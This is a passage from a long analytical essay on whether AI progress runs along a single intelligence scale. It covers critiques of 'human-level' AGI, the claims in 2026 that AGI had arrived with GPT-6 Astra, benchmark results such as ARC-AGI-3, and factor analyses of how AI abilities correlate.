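Legg and Hutter start from almost the same definition and reach the opposite conclusion, because they think they can supply the weights. *Universal Intelligence* describes their measure as free of subjective criteria, but the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking, as it did for the specialist and the generalist in the earlier example. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones determine almost all of an agent's score. Someone who thinks intelligence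 shows mainly in complicated situations could reasonably reject those weights.

The argument against a single scale is much weaker if different abilities rise and fall together, because most weightings would then rank systems in nearly the same order and the choice between them would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this by saying that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. In humans, scores on different mental tests tend to be correlated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a question to the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether the general factor behind this pattern might still make sense well beyond the human maximum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation in one species need not hold in another kind of mind. Researchers would have to measure whether it holds for AI.

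### "Human-level" as a standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that "human-level" is a shifting standard. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, then decided it was not enough. McCarthy, who named the field, reputedly joked, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Some of this shifting is reasonable, since Deep Blue won without the broader abilities people had expected chess to require.

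They call the standard vague because people can combine strengths and weaknesses in many ways. Suppose someone lists every type of task, gives each a weight and calculates an intelligence of 3.56 under "Model X". An about equally plausible "Model Y" will give a very different result.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, provides a real example. *A Definition of AGI* gives ten abilities equal weight and takes their ordinary average, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati uses a whole family of averages instead:

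total = ((s₁^p + ... + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The ordinary average is p = 1. Lower values of p penalise weak scores more heavily, and p = 0 stands for the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores multiplied together. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1. A system that scores 45 on both gets 45 at every value of p. The first system therefore ranks higher on the ordinary average and lower on the other two, although both abilities have equal weight throughout.

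Fourati applied these averages to the published scores of two OpenAI models. The results are percentages of the AGI standard:

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Intermediate rule (p = 0.5) | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or had barely started, depending on how its scores are averaged. Its geometric mean of 16 per cent also depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati recommends averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives GPT-4 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent. As support, Fourati cites the scores of 10 to 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.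 This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests have no common unit.

The last objection is that a human standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why they are not the standard. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human" is unclear, since people differ in culture, education and the tools they can use. Tools make a large difference, since a person with a notebook could keep up with a squirrel, and a language model that is bad at arithmetic can run a calculator. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" rather than a definition.

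People may still need a sociological comparison. An employer wants to know whether a system can do work that a person does now, and for that purpose human tasks are the right ones to test. The standard is then relative to a purpose without being arbitrary, but different purposes give different thresholds. AI might reach human level in accounting many years before it does in nursing, and neither date would be the arrival of AGI.

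### Whether AGI must come before superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the analogy of a mountain to separate two objections to the three-stage picture. The first applies even if intelligence has a single scale. A hiker who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but need not take the same path as other hikers. Similarly, if AI moved smoothly up the scale, it would have to pass through a human-level total, but it could do so with superhuman mathematics and very poor planning, without ever resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make a second, stronger objection, that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

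AGI therefore need not come before superintelligence if the term means strict AGI. If it means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, every superintelligence is also an AGI, so AGI cannot arrive after superintelligence. It could arrive long before superintelligence or at almost the same time.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, consider a stricter definition, under which AGI performs *all* tasks at the level of a human expert. They point out that this definition remains coherent however uneven AI is, because a system that falls short on some tasks has not yet qualified. The tasks need no weights, since strength at one cannot make up for failure at another. The definition does require an agreed list of tasks, and it is little help in judging how close a system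 is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that exceeds humans in 80 per cent of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contains. The 80 per cent figure also depends on how finely someone divides the domains.

This definition also moves AGI much closer to superintelligence. No human is an expert at everything, so a system that met the definition would already have a broader range of expertise than any individual. Its weakest ability would determine when it qualified, and its other abilities could keep improving until then, so by that point little might separate it from superintelligence.

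Waiting for humanlike AGI before preparing for superintelligence could therefore mean preparing too late. Schneider describes a standard view in which AGI improves itself, superintelligence follows rapidly, and humanity may have only one chance to control it. She agrees about the danger but thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without ever being AGI in the strict sense.

A safer approach is to watch for particular abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do this, requiring stricter protections once a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities. A company can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon without deciding how intelligent the model is overall.

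### What one error or one score can show

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that recognised the original gives an absurd answer for the altered version. Critics have often taken these "adversarial examples" as proof that such systems understand nothing. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it.

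Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019. Ilyas's team altered photographs until a classifier put them in the wrong category, for example mistaking a dog for a cat, and then labelled them with that wrong category. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier identified many ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations must have contained real information about the categories, even though people cannot see it.

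On this view, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people do for optical illusions. The error does not show that the system lacks broad ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that critics who think it does are assuming a linear scale of intelligence, but the point holds even on a linear scale, because even a chess grandmaster sometimes blunders terribly. Failures across many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence against broad ability. A single kind of absurd error can still matter a great deal in practice, and a hospital might sensibly reject a brilliant diagnostic system that occasionally makes mistakes no doctor would make.

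The same caution applies to high scores. Schneider reports that GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the SAT, a university entrance test, and in the 90th on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. A person with those scores probably has other abilities that help with a degree, because such abilities tend to go together, but a model may have learned to do well on the test without them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can already beat the average human.

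### Ranking without weights

Ranking two systems doesn't require weights when one is at least as good as the other at everything. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. GPT-5 scores higher on seven, and the two tie on the other three, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed. GPT-4 can't come out ahead under any choice of weights or any of Fourati's averages.

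Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It allows one system to be more intelligent than another even without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to this when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

This reply still requires someone to choose the tasks, and the list cannot include every computable environment, because then no agent would rank above any other, as Leike and Hutter proved. A partial ordering also fails to rank some of the pairs that matter most to the continuity thesis. A person does not rank above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue is better at chess, and does not rank above or below a savant system. A superintelligence that beat humans at every task on the list would rank above them. The ordering can therefore support the step from human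 to superintelligence, but not the step from narrow AI to human.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes a way to rank more pairs of agents by treating environments as voters, each favouring the agent that earns more reward there. Deciding by majority can produce a cycle. With three environments, A may beat B in two, B may beat C in two, and C may beat A in two. An ultrafilter avoids this by specifying, for every way of dividing the environments into two groups, which group decides the result. But there are many possible ultrafilters, and the choice between them is still arbitrary.

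A partial ordering also doesn't show how far apart two systems are, and the size of the gap depends on the measure used. GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ordinary average and more than three times as high on Fourati's combined measure. Fourati also considered a hypothetical successor that matched GPT-5 except that its score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30. The ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, to 61, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

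Genewein and colleagues defend a smooth total in a different way. They say the Legg-Hutter measure rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, while the abilities of actual systems may be jagged and improve unevenly. Both can be true, just as a stock index can rise steadily while individual shares jump about. They therefore answer the objection that AI is too uneven to have a total, but not Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there are many possible totals and no good reason to prefer one.

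### What the thesis loses

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, intelligence has no one true measure, and the single-scale claim holds only roughly, for gaps so large that every plausible measure gives the same ranking. This weakens the middle stage of the three most, because human-level intelligence is no longer a definite point that AI must reach. The smoothness claim can hold only for particular abilities or a particular index, since there is no further fact about whether intelligence itself improves smoothly.

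The case against a single scale barely weakens the carry-over claim. Google's transformer began as a method for translation and went on to improve many other abilities, which we can see without combining those abilities into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also agree with part of the continuity thesis. They say there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems, because all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general in others. They describe differences of degree in a very large number of directions rather than along a single line.

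The extension claim also survives if it is restated without a total. The process that brings AI to human level in some areas may continue until AI surpasses people in nearly all of them. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes this position. It answers "No" to the question in its title, which qualifies the language of smarter and less smart AIs on their page about thresholds. But it argues that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

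Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a general superintelligence is much less likely than a system with superhuman strengths and some lasting weaknesses. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and artificial minds have different architectures. This prediction does not follow from their argument about weights. A system could surpass humans at every task they listed, and any measure of how far it surpassed them overall would still be arbitrary.

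## The case that general AI has already arrived

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will pass through a definite human level. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also thinks no such threshold lies ahead, but his reason is that AI became general several years ago, when developers began to train large language models. If he is right, AI has already crossed the only real boundary between stages, and none remains between today's models and superintelligence.

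### The ENIAC comparison

In *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter from Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas compares the arrival of general AI models to the arrival of general-purpose computers. Engineers used to build computing machines for particular jobs, such as predicting tides. With ENIAC, a general-purpose machine from 1945, operators could set up a new kind of calculation without building a new machine. Computers have since become vastly faster, but he sees no second break in their history. He says AI had its own "ENIAC moment" when models that learned one predefined task gave way to general sequence predictors, which learn to continue whatever data they receive.

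Agüera y Arcas's main evidence is in-context learning, a model's ability to take up a new task from instructions or examples in its input, without retraining. Suppose a user invents an operation called "blicking" and tells a model that blicking 14 gives 71, blicking 23 gives 62 and blicking 40 gives 34. A capable model can work out that the rule is to add 3 and reverse the digits, so that blicking 65 gives 86, even though it was never trained on blicking. He concludes that such a model can do an effectively infinite set of tasks, because it can do "anything that can be described".

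Here "do" means little more than "attempt", since he adds that the model may perform below, at or above human level. In-context learning lets a model attempt an unlimited range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues require reliable performance.

The comparison with ENIAC is weakest on this point. Alan Turing showed that a universal computer can do any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory, so fast and slow computers differ only in degree. No such proof exists for language models, and a weak model with unlimited time may never find what a strong one finds. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have extended his idea of universality from computation to intelligence.

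### Language and the general task

According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that a language model can be general even though next-word prediction is a single task, like playing chess, because language is "AGI-complete". The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a good method for solving it would also solve the rest. Continuing the sentence "She left the ice cream in the car all afternoon, and when she came back it had" requires knowledge of what heat does to ice cream, and continuing other sentences requires knowledge of law, arithmetic or jealousy.

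Musser points out that human language is separable from reasoning, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. That is plausible, because a model trained on text has to learn about chess and music through language, while a person can also use eyes, ears and hands. But this dependence on text also suggests that language is not complete in the strict sense, because people write very little about some of their abilities, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Agüera y Arcas adds that a language model can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

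He goes further and says that "each narrow task contains the general task". He thinks a hugely powerful model trained to recognise handwriting could hold a philosophical conversation in handwriting if it were given enough handwritten treatises. A powerful enough image compressor would learn to read, because predicting the next word helps compress a picture of a newspaper. Even a lift with a microphone, trained only to take people to the right floor, would eventually contain a language model.

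His evidence is that neural networks trained for different purposes seem to arrive at the same internal representation of the world. The best-known study, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT in 2024, compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether the pictures a vision model treated as similar also had captions that a language model treated as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the match reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot. They also thought that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, since such systems can rely on shortcuts.

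The handwriting example depends on the treatises. Understanding a sentence does improve recognition, because it helps to tell whether a scrawled word is "clear" or "dear". But the gains shrink, and a recogniser would get nearly every word right long before it had to reason about free will. In other cases, the data contain no trace of the general task. AlphaZero learned from board-game moves, and no amount of computing power could have taught it English from them. A narrow task seems to include the general one only when its data record much of human life and a model must understand that record to make the last small improvements.

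The claim also weakens his own account of AI's history. He calls the arrival of general sequence predictors a "real step change", but if narrow tasks already contain the general one, the change was smaller than it looked. He accepts this, and says one could make a principled case for dating AGI to the 1940s, when the first machines learned to predict sequences. Palomilla, a machine of that era, could do little more than follow a flashlight down a hallway at MIT. A definition of AGI that might include Palomilla is of little use for judging what AI can do.

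### The declarations of 2026

In February 2026 four researchers then or recently at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, neither of which any individual person has, and does not require a humanlike design or superhuman abilities.

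Chen and colleagues assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test that other researchers at their university ran in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert performance, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two tiers and that the third was more than anyone requires of a person. Since then, general models have solved major open problems in mathematics, so the third tier is no longer clearly out of reach.

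Philosophers who discussed the article at Daily Nous mostly attacked its reliance on behaviour. Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent. In his view, people rightly infer intelligence from a human's answers because they know a human brain produced them, and the same answers from a computer are weaker evidence. This is a serious objection to the claim that models think as people do, but it matters less for the continuity thesis, whose middle stage is defined by what a system can do. Daniel Story found a problem that does bear on the thesis. The article defines AGI by human tasks, then calls it biased to expect a machine to do the ones that need a body. The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if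 the two were the same.

The next declarations came from companies. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman had proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to R&D World, Huang conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "0%".

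OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said most people's threshold would fall somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. Agüera y Arcas would expect roughly this kind of blurred boundary, since he regards any threshold along the path as arbitrary.

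Three days later Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang did, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Brockman also had a financial incentive. These incentives are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but they don't make either man wrong.

### How Astra did on the proposed tests

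The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, looked for such evidence a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. The paper compares Astra's results with a long list of proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine can create something its designers cannot account for) and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test (whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do). For the first two, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on several other abilities in the list.

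The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI reports that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The society also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a stronger model produced.

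The most relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* headline scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with another. Both setups used the same games but differed in what Astra could remember from one move to the next.

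In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The second setup preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only (standard) | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
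| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra effort made almost no difference when Astra kept its reasoning, but it helped a great deal when Astra had only its notes, probably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official setup then discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of a long game. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

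ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The higher score, achieved with reasoning preserved between moves, is a fairer comparison with people, who did not lose their train of thought after each move. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

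Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but predicted many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer.

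### Learning, data and originality

People keep getting better at a job for years, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so what it works out in one session is lost unless something saves it. Ben Thompson, interviewing Brockman for Stratechery, suggested that continuous learning might be what separates current models from AGI. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether memory is stored in the network or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to the person using it. He added that writing things down had already taken models further than seemed reasonable.

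The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are a small test of this reply. At maximum effort, Astra scored about 36 percentage points lower when it had to rely on its own notes than when it kept its reasoning, so notes work as memory but are a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. Brockman also said that instructions OpenAI staff had carefully written for its models during the year now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods on its own. In that case, the large gain came from training a new model rather than from notes an old one had accumulated.

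David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared the weakness to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and said that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. That is a good answer to anyone who denies that the models have any kind of general intelligence. It gives weaker support to the claim that they have reached human level, because many jobs consist largely of learning on the job.

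A separate objection is that models need too much data to learn. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Chen and colleagues had answered this kind of objection with the analogy that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The analogy works for skills a model already has, but it fails for skills the model has yet to acquire, because a slow learner will take longer to acquire those too.

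But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar games from fewer actions than most people, although it had needed enormous amounts of data to become that good at learning. Bach's standard is therefore more an objection to how developers make these models than to what the finished models can do. It also exceeds the human level, since he asks for a system that learns better than people from less reading.

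Goertzel's complaint is about originality. After using Astra, he told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Taken literally, the first claim is high praise, because a system that matches Goertzel on the tasks he gave it is well above the median adult. The second claim is harder to assess. Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and other general models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Goertzel may have in mind something broader, such as starting a new field or having questions of one's own. Most people never start a field, though nearly everyone has questions of their own. Chen and colleagues concede that current models do not form goals independently, but they think intelligence does not require it, and they compare a model to an oracle that speaks only when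 consulted.

### Tests that ask for more than a person can do

Some proposed tests are so hard that nearly every human would fail them. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by that date. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. The tasks are:

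- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
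- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet, a remark quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. This already understated what AI could do. Astra had put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, though the bet requires success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is also a strong candidate for the discovery task, if the judges count mathematics. They have not yet ruled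 on any of the tasks.

A reader of the original bet objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks come close to requiring superintelligence, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* repeats the complaint. The scoring rules support the objection, since a system that failed only those three tasks would finish with seven successes and lose, even though it could do everything an ordinary adult can and more. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. That is reasonable, but it does not follow that a lower score shows AI is not general.

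The same is true of a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. According to the Free Press Journal in October 2026, he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date is useful because the model could not have read the answer. But the model would also have much less text to learn from, so it might fail for lack of data rather than lack of originality. Almost no physicist of the time could have passed the test either. Hassabis can still defend it, because he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which includes Einstein's.

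Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, takes the opposite approach and looks for easy tasks. He told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such failures count against Astra only if the definition of AGI requires every task rather than most. Agüera y Arcas requires only generality, so he can accept every failure that Walsh finds. Most of the disagreement over Astra is about how to define AGI, and better test results would not end it.

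### Superintelligence in human groups

Some writers think that superintelligence, too, already exists. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they can do things that no individual can. His example in Harvard University's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. No worker could learn everything about how to make a car, but workers given well-chosen information about the wider process found ways to improve their own step.

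Agüera y Arcas says much the same of humanity as a whole. In *Evolutionary Transition* he calls individual people only "smart-ish", and suggests that a random city dweller probably could not explain how a flush toilet works. He cites a 2006 study in which most people could not correctly draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle, even if they owned one. He regards pretrained models as compressed versions of this collective intelligence because they learn from what humanity has written.

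He also offers a different history as an alternative to the three stages. Biologists use the term "major evolutionary transition" for the rare occasions when separate living things combined into a larger whole, with a division of labour and new ways of passing on information. Animals formed from single cells this way, and colonies formed from individual insects. He thinks cities and industry were later examples and that AI, as a partnership between people and machines, is the next. On this account, the individual human was never the natural unit for measuring intelligence, so nothing special happens when a machine overtakes a person.

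However, this mostly doesn't address the continuity thesis, which is about what machines will be able to do, because a corporation is made of people. By the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, a superintelligence has to outperform large human organisations, and calling those organisations superintelligent doesn't settle whether a machine will outperform them. Weyl is mainly concerned with how engineers should build AI. He thinks systems that are separate from people become dangerous and less useful because they lack human feedback, and that argument doesn't depend on calling corporations superintelligent.

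The comparison does show that a group can far exceed its members' abilities without any of them becoming more intelligent, so a collection of AI systems might do the same. Thousands of copies of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof already worked this way. Human organisations also divide labour, but they cannot copy their most capable members.

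## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

The objection that any overall score for intelligence is arbitrary is much weaker if AI abilities rise and fall together. Researchers have found that when one model beats another on one benchmark, a standard test for AI, it usually beats it on most other benchmarks too. Yet the same model can be far better than people at one task and worse than them at another.

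### Extracting a common factor

The method comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single variable, now known as g, explained the pattern. To look for something similar in AI, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread, then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If it accounts for much of the variation in the table, and every test has a positive weight, the tests share a common factor.

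The share it accounts for depends on how strongly the tests correlate and on how many there are. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component of k tests explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in scores. With 40 such tests, it explains about 51 per cent. Even with five uncorrelated tests it explains 20 per cent, so a high figure from a short list of tests is weaker evidence that abilities rise together than it looks.

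Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for g, the general factor in human intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a first component that accounted for 90 per cent, but used only 19 models and five tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

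Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a lower figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Across a longer and more varied list of benchmarks, the first component explained about half of the variation. Most of the rest looked like noise, with the possible exception of a second component that was high for models good at operating a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

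Not every study finds a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and an earlier team found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, since researchers can find a separate ability only if they include tests that measure it.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Most models have been tested on only some benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A teacher could similarly compare two pupils who sat different exams by looking at other pupils who sat both. The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark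 pairs.

Their formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula predicts 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5. A computer adjusts all the values until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Only differences between C and D matter, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

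Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. It scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

A formula that uses one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

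Genewein and colleagues call this method a "sound framework" for projecting future capabilities. It is weaker support for their view that intelligence forms a continuum, because the formula assumes a single capability from the start. Ho and colleagues say that a single number "of course" cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. The method would have produced an index even if the abilities were unrelated, but that index would have predicted badly. The evidence is therefore the good fit, part of which may come from comparing old models with new ones.

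### Old models and new ones

Suppose that developers release two models in each of three successive years, and that all six take the same two tests.

| Year | First model: test A, test B | Second model: test A, test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 |
| 2 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |
| 3 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.92, and the first component explains 96 per cent of the variation. Within each year, however, the model that does better on test A does worse on test B, so the correlation is perfectly negative. The common factor reflects only the rise in both scores over time, so it would not help anyone choose between the two models of year 3.

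Real benchmark data have the same weakness. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is almost as high between different kinds of benchmark (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

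Of these analyses, only Krakauer's removes the effect of release date. For each test, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. In the example of six models, this leaves every model 5 points above the line on one test and 5 below on the other, and the common factor disappears. The common factor remained in the real data, where all ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated, by 0.71 on average, and the first component explained 77 per cent of the variation instead of 90. This is good evidence that the common factor is more than an effect of release date, though 19 models is a very small sample.

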